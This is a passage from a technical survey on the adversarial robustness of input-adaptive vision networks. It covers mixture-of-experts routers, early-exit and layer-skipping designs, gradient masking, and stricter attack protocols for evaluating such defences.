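Here F is the mixture, and f₂ is the expert with the second-largest routing weight on the perturbed image. The penalty is small when that expert gives similar outputs for the clean and perturbed images. (A formula in the paper's appendix sums the penalty over all experts instead.) Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 81.68 to 77.81 percent and raised accuracy under PGD from 64.13 to 69.09 percent. At β = 9, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think the penalty then kept the experts close to the meaningless outputs they produce early in training. The penalty also measures only consistency, so an expert that gives every image the same answer scores zero.

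They compared RT-ER with other ways of training the same kind of mixture, including AdvMoE, the method from *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.81% | 52.54% | 38.90% |
| AdvMoE | 76.83% | 58.67% | 44.17% |
| RT-ER | 77.81% | 69.09% | 54.36% |

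RT-ER's headline result is 69.09 percent accuracy under PGD, more than 15 points above the 53.74 percent that ordinary adversarial training reached. Its accuracy is about 15 points lower under AutoAttack, though that figure is reported with a standard accuracy of 75.92 percent and so probably comes from a different training run. All three mixtures lost 14 or 15 points between PGD and AutoAttack, whereas the static network of Mądry and colleagues lost less than two. PGD therefore seems to be a poor guide to the robustness of networks with hard routers, even after adversarial training. RT-ER still leads AdvMoE by 10 points under AutoAttack, which counts in its favour. But it was compared only with other mixtures, and without a single ResNet18 trained with equal care, we can't tell whether the experts and the router contributed anything.

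Zhang, Xu and colleagues knew that top-1 routing could defeat gradient attacks, so they added a test for it. They replaced the hard choice with an average of all the experts, weighted by the router, and computed perturbations on this smooth version. RT-ER kept 68.96 percent accuracy, almost exactly its PGD figure. But the mixture trained on clean images kept 46.02 percent on the same test, although its true robust accuracy is below 3 percent. The attack missed adversarial examples for more than 40 of every 100 images on that network, so RT-ER's result doesn't show that it is robust.

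The experiments on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, used vision transformers as experts and a perturbation budget of 2/255. RT-ER kept 56.79 percent accuracy under PGD on the whole network, but 46.32 percent when the attack targeted only the experts. Ordinary adversarial training kept 50.94 and 42.09 percent, so RT-ER's lead was almost six points under the whole-network attack and about four under the expert-only attack.

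RT-ER costs some 14 points of standard accuracy compared with training on clean images. To recover them, Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned to their dual model, with an RT-ER mixture as the robust half, which has the weight α in the blend. They first combined two mixtures that they had trained separately, and then went on to train the halves jointly, alternating between two updates. One update trains the robust half on the RT-ER loss, and the other trains both halves to classify clean images correctly as a blend. With α = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

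| Dual model | Standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack on the standard half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves trained separately | 89.81% | 67.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| Halves trained jointly | 92.29% | 74.62% | 54.55% | 45.55% |

Joint training helps under every attack, and a standard accuracy of 92 percent is unusually high for a network with any robustness. But the tightest bounds, in the last column, are 53 and 29 points below the PGD figures. Even these may be too high, because the standard half is the kind of mixture whose accuracy fell to 3 percent when the attack froze the router and targeted its experts, and the published tests of the dual model don't include that attack.

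### Lessons from broken defences

Hard routers are a recent example of an old problem, in which a defence seems robust because attacks cannot use its gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to unusable gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The paper distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, those that are random, and those that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Gradients can also vanish or explode in networks that run a numerical solver.

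One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles a set of hard gates. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, each set to 1 if the value exceeds that bit's threshold. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the true thresholds on the forward pass but replaced each step with a ramp to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

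The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For gates, it matters that the approximation should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and his colleagues smoothed the forward pass too, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed entirely against another defence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues smoothed both passes, which may be why their test found so little. Smoothing both can work, though, as it did in the averaged copy that broke "Ensemble everything everywhere".

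The width of the smoothing, T, also matters. In the one-dimensional example, the hard gate can be replaced with a blend that gives path B the weight 1/(1 + e^((x − 0.15)/T)). With T = 0.1, the slope of the blended score at 0.30 is +0.41, so PGD moves left, reaches 0.10 and finds the error. With T = 0.02, the slope is −0.98, almost the same as with the hard gate, and PGD moves right to 0.50 as before. Designers could avoid the problem by building the network with a soft gate from the start. *Divided We Fall* (2025) uses one in a mixture of experts to improve gradient flow during adversarial training, although this requires more computation.

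By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler, and many targeted the one component the defence depended on. Tramèr and colleagues also found that attacks that don't use the network's gradients can outperform those that do, and that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image defeats k-winners-take-all, which keeps only a layer's largest activations. They consider transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a different network, less effective. These seldom succeed on more than half the images, so they can't refute a claim of 40 percent robust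 accuracy, for example.

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defences that add a "dummy" class for each real class. An attack that lowers the score for "cat" tends to push the image into "dummy cat", which the network maps back to "cat". On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 58.61 percent under AutoAttack but 29.52 percent under an attack that lowered both scores at once. A similar error can occur with early-exit networks, since an attack may fool the final classifier while the image exits at an earlier one.

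*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, beat white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

Some researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case, and are especially concerned about networks with injected noise. The router with 3,072 inputs is another reason for caution, because random sampling would almost never reach its second expert, however weak that expert is.

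*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it. One defence resisted attacks that used gradients computed through it, but failed against attacks that used a substitute's gradients or no gradients at all. For another, attacks that used the true gradient were the strongest or a close second, as one would expect from a network that doesn't mask its gradients.

Evaluators can also test the attack itself. In a method by Zimmermann and colleagues, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used, the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one for every image. The attack in the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found one for 60 percent of images.

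Language-model agents can now partly automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues insisted nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had agents try to break published defences. Their best ensemble of agents broke 87 percent of the defences written as exercises and 37 percent of those in researchers' own code. Agents have improved since, so a designer can now have a defence attacked cheaply before publishing it. Designers need such tests, since the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

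### An order for testing adaptive networks

*Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and random defences. For networks with gates, the failures above suggest starting with ordinary PGD and AutoAttack on the unmodified network to get reference figures. Every later step computes perturbations on an altered version of the network, but the evaluator must score them on the original. The evaluator should also save the perturbed images and have a separate program check the size of the perturbations and the labels. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues recommend this because a bug in the first version of their attack let perturbations grow far beyond the budget.

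1. *Attack through a smoothed gate.* Try several widths, and smooth the backward pass alone as well as both passes. Suspect masking if accuracy falls clearly below the reference, or if it changes a lot with the width. If nothing changes, go on anyway, since the smoothed attack of Zhang, Xu and colleagues barely dented a mixture with almost no robustness.

2. *Attack each path with the gate frozen.* With four experts in one layer this takes four attacks per image. With many gated layers the combinations multiply, and the evaluator has to settle for the likeliest paths. A frozen-gate attack that beats the attack on the whole network is the clearest evidence of masking, as when 52.54 percent became 3.11.

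3. *Attack the gate.* Raise the raw score of each alternative path until the gate switches, then raise the classification loss without letting it switch back. The previous step can miss such cases. Change path B's score in the one-dimensional example to 0.05 − x. An attack on the frozen path B now goes to 0.50, where the real gate chooses path A and the answer is correct, whereas pushing the gate below 0.15 exposes the error. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, likewise report that attacking router and experts jointly is much more damaging. Be suspicious if labels change as soon as the gate switches, because the network then depends on the gate to keep images away from a weak path. A gate that never switches even under a huge budget is probably saturated.

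4. *Average over randomness.* Compute each gradient from many draws, and repeat the final test. Ten draws were enough for a defence in *Obfuscated Gradients* that randomly drops activations, while "Ensemble everything everywhere" took about a hundred. If accuracy is still falling as the number of draws grows, the figure isn't ready to report.

5. *Add transfer and gradient-free attacks.* Good sources for transfer are the smoothed copy and a static network made from a single path, because they closely resemble the target. For the gradient-free attack, Square Attack with many restarts is the obvious choice. A white-box attacker knows everything that these attacks use and more, so any image that only they can break means that the earlier steps were too weak.

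6. *Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.* Taking the lowest of several averages is not enough. AutoAttack left RT-ER with 54.36 percent when aimed at the whole network, 57.86 when aimed at the experts and 54.84 when aimed at the router, from a standard accuracy of 75.92. If all three attacks broke the same images as far as possible, 54.36 percent would survive. If they broke entirely different ones, only 15.22 percent would. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, as attacks tend to break the same fragile images, but the published averages don't settle it. A combined figure far below the best single attack means that each attack misses many images that another one finds, and a further attack would then probably find more.

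## Early exits: training, attacks and measured gains

An attacker can target both the several classifiers in an early-exit network and the rule that decides which classifier's output is used. Published tests of these networks vary which exits the attack targets, but almost none of them attack the exit rule.

### RDI-Nets

Hu and colleagues built Robust Dynamic Inference Networks (RDI-Nets) by attaching small classifiers to existing networks at evenly spaced points, which added less than 2 percent to the FLOPs. Their main example is ResNet-38, a 38-layer convolutional network, to which they added six exits before the final one. Each exit uses every layer up to its own position, so all seven share the earliest layers.

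The exit rule compares the entropy of the predicted probabilities p,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

with a threshold t_k at each exit k. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 for a prediction that puts everything on one class and 2.30 for one that rates all ten equally likely. The thresholds in ResNet-38 rise from 0.32 at the first exit to 1.35 at the sixth. A prediction split 90 to 10 between two classes has an entropy of 0.325, so that image narrowly misses the first exit. At the fifth exit, where the threshold is 1.12, even an equal split between three classes is good enough. (An appendix to the paper states the inequality the wrong way round.)

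Training has to make every exit accurate and robust. For a network with N exits, Hu and colleagues minimise a joint loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Big[L\big(f_i(x),y\big)+L\big(f_i(x^{adv}),y\big)\Big]$$

where f_i is the classifier at exit i, x is the clean image and x^adv is a perturbed copy. The weights w_i run from 0.5 at the first two exits to 2 at the final one.

The open choice is how to compute x^adv, since each exit has its own loss. Hu and colleagues defined three attacks and used them for both training and testing:

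- The *single attack* raises the loss of one chosen exit and ignores the rest.
- The *average attack* raises the mean loss over all exits.
- The *max-average attack* runs a single attack on each exit in turn, then keeps whichever of the resulting images has the highest mean loss over all exits.

The max-average attack is a compromise between the single and average attacks. A single attack is strong at the exit it targets but may have no effect at the exit the image takes, while the average attack spreads its budget over exits the image never reaches. The max-average attack takes a lot of computation, because a network with seven exits needs seven runs of PGD for every training image.

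These results are for ResNet-38 on CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD. The last row gives the average number of multiplications per clean image.

| Attack at test time | Trained against final exit only | Trained against average attack | Trained against max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.74% | 82.42% | 83.79% |
| Single, exit 1 | 12.02% | 71.56% | 69.71% |
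| Single, exit 2 | 5.58% | 66.67% | 63.11% |
| Single, final exit | 42.74% | 47.52% | 49.82% |
| Average | 9.14% | 42.09% | 43.32% |
| Max-average | 7.15% | 40.53% | 43.43% |
| Multiplications | 48.3 million | 56.9 million | 57.8 million |

Extra exits can make a network much less robust. The network in the first column looks about as robust as an ordinary one when the attack targets its final classifier, but an attack on the second exit reduces its accuracy to 5.58 percent, because most images can leave through an exit that wasn't trained to resist attacks.

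Max-average training does much better. Hu and colleagues define the network's worst case as its lowest accuracy under any of nine attacks (one on each of the seven exits, plus the average and max-average attacks), and here it is 43.32 percent. The static ResNet-38, adversarially trained in the usual way, had a robust accuracy of 42.29 percent and a standard accuracy of 83.62 percent, and it used 79.4 million multiplications. The RDI-Net gained 1.03 points of robust accuracy and 0.17 points of standard accuracy with 27 percent less computation. With MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, computation fell by 30 percent and robust accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

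The saving in computation is large, and I would trust it more than the gain in robustness.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a percentage point, and Hu and colleagues report a single figure per network. Training against the average attack instead produced a worst-case accuracy of 40.53 percent, which is below the static network's. Their worst case is the lowest of nine average accuracies, not the share of images classified correctly under all nine attacks. If slightly more than 1 percent of images are classified correctly under the average attack but misclassified under one of the other eight, the lead over the static network disappears. However, the static network faced only one attack.

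Hu and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, mostly forms of PGD, and did not test against AutoAttack. Under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the RDI-Net's worst-case accuracy was 51.05 percent, against 51.11 for the static network. An attack that weighted the exits at random left accuracy at 44.86 percent, so it was weaker than the attack that weighted them equally. The WRM attack lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, too little to tell two networks apart.

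The paper also compares the RDI-Net with static networks that use similar amounts of computation. Pruning ResNet-38 before adversarially training it gave a robust accuracy more than two points lower than the RDI-Net's, at about 49 million multiplications. But ATMC, which compresses a network and trains it for robustness at the same time, reached 43.02 percent robust accuracy and 83.81 percent standard accuracy with 56.8 million multiplications. The RDI-Net's robust accuracy of 43.32 percent is only 0.3 points higher, for slightly more computation. A carefully compressed static network therefore gets nearly all of the benefit without any exits.

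### NEO-KD

A perturbation aimed at one exit often fools others because they share layers. In *NEO-KD*, Ham, Park and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this by training the exits to make different mistakes. They used knowledge distillation, in which one classifier learns to reproduce another's predicted probabilities, and added two terms to the joint loss of Hu and colleagues.

The first term pulls each exit's prediction on the attacked image towards the average of its own and its immediate neighbours' predictions on the clean image. This average is a better target than a single exit's prediction, and it differs slightly from exit to exit.

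The second term gives each exit its own set of wrong classes. For example, a network might have three exits and four classes, with class 1 correct. On the clean image, each exit predicts four probabilities. The method keeps the first and second for exit 1, the first and third for exit 2, and the first and fourth for exit 3. It sets the others to zero, rescales each pair to sum to one, and trains each exit to output its own pair on the attacked image. If exit 1 is wrong, it should lean towards class 2, while exit 2 should lean towards class 3. The method randomly reassigns the wrong classes every epoch.

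Under the average attack, NEO-KD raised the average robust accuracy of a three-exit network on CIFAR-10 to 44.20 percent, from 40.04 percent with ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, with five exits and a budget of 2/255, it raised accuracy from 25.58 to 29.98 percent. The gains were smaller under the max-average attack, at about 1.5 to 2.4 points on the four colour datasets. Neither of NEO-KD's terms accounts for the improvement alone. On CIFAR-10, the neighbour term alone gave 40.97 percent, and the wrong-class term alone gave 39.01 percent, which is lower than with neither term.

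These averages include every exit's prediction for every image. Ham and colleagues also tested a rule that uses confidence to choose an exit for each image, and combined that exit's prediction with those of the earlier exits. Under the average attack on CIFAR-10, NEO-KD needed 10.6 million operations per image to reach 41.21 percent accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training needed 20.5 million to reach the same accuracy.

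It is less clear whether the exits make more independent mistakes. Ham and colleagues attacked each of seven exits on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, and measured how often the perturbation also fooled each of the others. The average rate was 23.68 percent with ordinary adversarial training and 20.12 percent with NEO-KD. But the attacks' average success rate at the exits they targeted also fell, from 77.2 to 60.8 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.31 for ordinary training and 0.33 for NEO-KD. A successful attack was therefore about as likely to fool another exit under either method, and the improvement seems to come from stronger individual exits.

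Ham and colleagues compared NEO-KD only with other ways of training multi-exit networks, including two methods designed for static networks that they adapted to several exits. The results therefore don't show whether a NEO-KD network is more robust than a static one of the same size.

On CIFAR-100, NEO-KD's accuracy was 22.82 percent under 100-step PGD but 39.35 percent under AutoAttack, which should have raised concern because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. Ham and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled all seven exits at once. An image that fooled six therefore counted as a failure, and an attack that discards its failures returns an image that fools none. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that their adapted versions of the attacks are relatively weak. The scores under AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack are also identical to two decimals at all seven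 exits, which looks like a copying error. NEO-KD's lead over ordinary adversarial training was 4.8 points under PGD and 1.4 under AutoAttack.

### When the attack targets the wrong exit

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, argue that most earlier results overstated robustness because the exits the attacker chose to target differed from those the defender chose to use for prediction.

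Their clearest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 with four exits that always answers from the third. It isn't input-adaptive, so the right target is obvious. Xu and colleagues attacked it in several ways anyway:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 75.44% | 80.15% |
| Exit 2 | 65.41% | 74.28% |
| Exit 3 (the one in use) | 43.24% | 42.41% |
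| Exit 4 | 54.12% | 59.34% |
| Average of all exits | 50.51% | 56.49% |

Attacking the neighbouring fourth exit overstates robust accuracy by 11 percentage points under PGD and 17 under AutoAttack. Attacking all the exits together is also poorly targeted, because three quarters of the loss is for classifiers whose predictions are never used.

The table also shows how AutoAttack can seem weaker than PGD. With the right target it is slightly stronger, but with any wrong target it leaves accuracy 5 to 9 points higher. This is probably because parts of AutoAttack stop once the target gives a wrong label, and one part looks for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. The resulting image lies only just across the target's decision boundary, so another exit may still classify it correctly. PGD keeps raising the loss for all 100 steps and pushes the image much further across, which makes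 other exits more likely to misclassify it too. If accuracy on an early-exit network is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, the evaluator should therefore suspect that AutoAttack has the wrong target.

Other experiments confirm that exits can fail on different perturbations. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), an attack on one layer's classifier reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero but only partly affected classifiers at other depths. The paper's defence relies on this difference and combines classifiers from several layers.

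That didn't protect the network when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked all its layers together. Their attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9 to 13.6 percent, much as it had on CIFAR-10. Even when exits fail on different perturbations, a single perturbation can fool them all.

### AIMER: choosing the target by game theory

For a network that doesn't always use the same exit, Xu and colleagues propose an evaluation called AIMER (adaptive evaluation of multi-exit robustness). It keeps the attack algorithm, such as PGD, and changes only the target:

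1. Estimate how often the network answers from each exit. For a confidence rule, AIMER runs the average attack on a few hundred images and counts where they leave.
2. Measure accuracy for every pairing of attacked exits and answering exits. Either side may also use a combination of exits, so a network with four exits has 15 options per side and 225 pairings.
3. Weight the accuracies by the frequencies from step 1, and find the target with the lowest expected accuracy.
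4. Attack that target on every test image.

A small invented example has two exits, A and B:

| | Exit A answers | Exit B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on exit A | 46% | 56% |
| Attack on exit B | 56% | 44% |

Suppose 30 percent of images exit at A and 70 percent at B. Attacking A reduces expected accuracy to 0.3 × 46 + 0.7 × 56 = 53.0 percent, and attacking B reduces it to 0.3 × 56 + 0.7 × 44 = 47.6 percent, so AIMER always attacks B, which is the wrong target for the 30 percent of images that exit at A. An attacker who targeted the exit each image uses would reduce accuracy to 0.3 × 46 + 0.7 × 44 = 44.6 percent.

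Xu and colleagues' headline result is that robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 13.52 points lower when measured with AIMER than with earlier methods. That figure comes from a ResNet-18 that always uses the prediction from its third exit. Its robust accuracy was 55.92 percent under the max-average attack and 42.40 percent under AIMER. Attacking only the third exit gave 42.41 percent, so finding the flaw didn't require game theory.

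The effect is much smaller for networks that choose exits by confidence. The next table compares the score under AIMER with the lowest score under the older attacks (on the final exit, average or max-average). The VGG-16 network classifies photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | AutoAttack, best older target | AutoAttack, AIMER | 100-step PGD, best older target | 100-step PGD, AIMER |
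|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39.50% | 38.56% | 35.98% | 35.69% |
| MSDNet | 34.22% | 33.64% | 38.40% | 33.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.29% | 54.98% | 49.53% | 49.10% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 47.32% | 47.02% | 47.90% | 46.68% |
| L2W-DEN | 63.12% | 62.15% | 44.67% | 41.86% |
| RANet | 43.75% | 43.39% | 43.50% | 42.38% |

Under AutoAttack, AIMER lowers the score by 0.3 to 0.9 points on the first three networks and by at most 1.0 point on the rest. In each case, the best older target was the max-average attack. The largest difference under PGD is 4.7 points, on MSDNet, which was designed from the start to have several exits.

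These small differences could mean that the older results for input-adaptive networks were roughly right, or that AIMER shares their weakness. The table supports the second explanation for at least some of the networks, because it shows the same warning sign as before. Even with AIMER's choice of target, AutoAttack leaves higher accuracy than PGD on five of the six networks, with a gap of 20 points on L2W-DEN.

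Of the six networks, only VGG-16 was trained with Hu and colleagues' method, and its scores barely changed. The other five used a faster training method that had scored 30.62 percent on CIFAR-10 in NEO-KD's experiments, against 40.04 percent for ordinary adversarial training. Xu and colleagues didn't report retesting NEO-KD.

AIMER is also faster than averaging gradients over random choices of exit, which works about as well if the attacker takes enough samples. On one ResNet-18, averaging 20 samples per step left 45.12 percent accuracy and took 78 milliseconds per image. AIMER left 45.22 percent and took 4 milliseconds per image, after about 100 seconds of preparation.

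### NEED: choosing the exit at random

If a mismatch makes attacks less effective, a defender can try to cause one deliberately. Xu and colleagues do this with NEED (Nash equilibrium enhanced defence), which randomly selects the exits that produce the output, using probabilities that minimise the damage from the attacker's best choice of target.

In the two-exit example, a network that always answers from A has 46 percent accuracy, because the attacker simply targets A. Suppose it answers from A with probability q instead. An attack on A then leaves 46q + 56(1 − q) = 56 − 10q percent, and an attack on B leaves 56q + 44(1 − q) = 44 + 12q. The attacker picks whichever is lower, so the defender does best where they are equal:

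$$56-10q=44+12q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{12}{22}\approx0.545$$

Both attacks then leave about 50.5 percent, 4.5 points more than before. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. With more exits and combinations, the same reasoning gives a linear program that a computer can solve quickly.

The gain comes entirely from keeping the draw secret, since neither exit has become more robust. An attacker who knew each draw would target the right exit every time and reduce accuracy to 0.545 × 46 + 0.455 × 44 = 45.1 percent. The gain also shrinks if the attacker can hurt both exits at once. If a joint attack left 49 percent accuracy at A and 48 percent at B, the defender could achieve at most 48.7 percent by mixing the two exits.

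Xu and colleagues say that NEED improves on static networks with the same backbone by up to 5.58 points. That figure comes from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They trained the network in four ways, and the gains depend heavily on the attack:

| Adversarial training method | Static, averaged-gradient PGD | NEED, averaged-gradient PGD | Static, AutoAttack | NEED, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
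| PGD | 46.43% | 46.63% | 43.09% | 46.07% |
| TRADES | 45.83% | 45.92% | 42.06% | 47.77% |
| MART | 42.86% | 44.07% | 38.58% | 43.58% |
| FAT | 42.84% | 45.62% | 38.03% | 43.61% |

(MART and FAT are variants of adversarial training.) NEED gains 3.0 to 5.7 points under AutoAttack, but only 0.1 to 2.8 under PGD with gradients averaged over the random draws, the attack best suited to a random defence. On the static networks, AutoAttack is three to five points stronger than 100-step PGD, as expected. On the NEED networks, it is at most one point stronger, and with TRADES it is two points weaker. Much of the gain under AutoAttack therefore probably comes from attacks on the wrong exit.

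NEED also has little to do with input-adaptive inference. Its draw doesn't depend on the image, so an easy photograph is as likely to run through the whole network as a hard one. But the same experiments include a useful comparison between a static network, a multi-exit network that always uses its main exit, and the same multi-exit network with a confidence rule. All the scores are robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with AIMER's targets:

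| Network | Static, single exit | Multi-exit, main exit only | Multi-exit, confidence rule | Multi-exit, NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.82% | 50.65% | 51.30% | 52.77% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.35% | 42.33% | 42.33% | 45.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 43.78% | 49.37% | 49.23% | 50.78% |
| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | – | 32.84% | 44.12% | 48.03% |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | – | 38.03% | 44.20% | 45.92% |

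On the first three networks, the confidence rule changes robust accuracy by 0.65, 0.00 and −0.14 points. WideResNet gains more than five points from training with extra exits, and it keeps that gain without using them at inference. A static network could therefore get the same benefit from this training.

L2W-DEN and RANet, which were designed for early exits, are the exceptions. Their confidence rules add 11 and 6 points respectively. L2W-DEN's gain is hard to believe because its AutoAttack and PGD results differ by 20 points. RANet's results differ by only one point, so its gain is more credible, though the attack on it still used one choice of target for all images.

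### Attacking the exit that the image takes

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which exit will produce the prediction. This is reasonable for NEED, which draws the exit at random after the attacker has acted, but not for a confidence rule, which always sends the same image to the same exit. A white-box attacker can run the network to find out which exit that is. In their supplement, they acknowledge that random choice is only a substitute for the real rule.

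An invented example shows what the existing attacks can miss. A network has two exits and ten classes, and an image leaves at the first exit if the entropy there is below 0.32. The attacker has found two perturbations within the budget:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1: probability of the correct class | 5% | 2% |
| Exit 1: probabilities of wrong classes | 55% and 40% | 97% and 1% |
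| Exit 1: entropy | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Exit 2: probability of the correct class | 20%, others 8.9% each | 90% |
| Mean loss over both exits | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Network's answer | correct, from exit 2 | wrong, from exit 1 |

The average attack selects perturbation 1 because its mean loss is higher. Under this perturbation, the first exit misclassifies the image with low confidence, so the image continues to the second exit, which narrowly classifies it correctly. Perturbation 2 makes the first exit misclassify the image with high confidence, so the image never reaches the classifier that would have corrected the mistake.

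An attack designed for the exit rule would try each exit k in turn and maximise

$$L\big(f_k(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\big[H_k-t_k\big]_+-\lambda\sum_{j<k}\big[t_j-H_j\big]_+$$

where H_j is the entropy at exit j on the perturbed image, λ sets the strength of the penalties, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The first penalty makes exit k confident enough to answer, and the second keeps the image from leaving earlier. The final exit answers every image that reaches it, so it needs only the second penalty. Entropy changes smoothly with the image, so the attacker has a gradient to follow even though the decision to stop is abrupt. For the RDI-Net with seven exits, this would take seven runs of PGD per image, as many as the max-average attack. An image would count as robust only if it survived all seven.

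None of the evaluations by Hu, Ham or Xu and their colleagues includes such an attack. The closest existing one is the "Early Attack" from Haque and Yang's *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (2023). It changes the label at every early exit but keeps the final classifier's label the same, so checking only the final output would not reveal it. On networks without adversarial training, it succeeded for 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet and 96 percent of CIFAR-100 images, while PGD succeeded for none. It did much worse on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 (35 percent) and MobileNet (11 percent). Haque and Yang attribute this to closely spaced exits, which are harder to fool separately.

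The Early Attack shows that an attacker can control exits independently, but its loss doesn't include confidence. If the early exits misclassify an image with low confidence, the image continues to the final classifier, which still gives its original prediction. The attack also keeps perturbations small with a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so its success rates aren't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

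Haque and Yang conclude that early-exit networks are more robust than static ones, mainly because perturbations computed on a static network fooled early-exit networks less often than perturbations computed on early-exit networks fooled static ones. This result concerns attackers who don't know the network and provides little evidence about white-box attacks. A mismatch between the exits could also produce it.

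Other researchers have attacked the exit rule for different purposes. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) perturbed images to make them exit the network later and waste computation. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that their white-box attack also lowered accuracy by 75 to 99 percent. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the choice of exit to reveal private information about the input.

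Newer training methods have concentrated on errors that occur without an attack. *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) uses held-out images to set each exit's threshold so that the error rate among images that exit early stays below a user-chosen limit. This guarantee requires the test images to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that they could have been drawn in any order from the same source. Random corruption can break that condition, and so does an attacker who searches for confidently wrong predictions at an early exit.

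## Skipped layers and depth set by a numerical solver

An early exit can only cut off the end of a network, whereas a layer-skipping network can leave out blocks in the middle. A network built around a numerical solver can repeat one block, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. Researchers have claimed that both kinds are robust even without adversarial training, but most of these claims relied on tests with weak attacks.

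### Layer skipping

*Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (Veit and Belongie, 2017) introduced ConvNet-AIG, a residual network with a gate before each block that can skip it. Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input. The gate averages each channel of the incoming features over the whole image and passes the averages through a tiny two-layer network, which outputs one score for running the block and one for skipping it. The gate then adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to both scores and picks the higher. With this noise, the probability of running the block equals the softmax of the scores, so if the "run" score is higher by 2, the block runs 88 percent of the time. An extra term in the training loss pushes each block towards a target rate of use. On ImageNet, the network learned to use different blocks for animals and for man-made objects,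 although the loss had no term for this.

Veit and Belongie attacked a 50-layer ConvNet-AIG and an ordinary ResNet-50 with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. ConvNet-AIG was more accurate at every attack strength, and it kept its lead when they compressed the attacked images as JPEGs, a simple defence that helped both networks. They reported the lead only as a curve. At an attack strength of 0.047 (12/255), ConvNet-AIG's accuracy fell from 74.62 to 11 percent, but its gates ran each block on images of birds at nearly the same rate as before.

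This suggests that an attacker can fool such a network without affecting its gates. It doesn't show that the gates are robust, because the attack didn't target them. Veit and Belongie acknowledge this and propose attacks on the gates for future work. The rates are also averages over all the bird images, so they would stay the same if one image started using a block that another stopped using. Veit and Belongie suggest that the gates' noise masked the perturbation, or that averaging over the image cancelled it.

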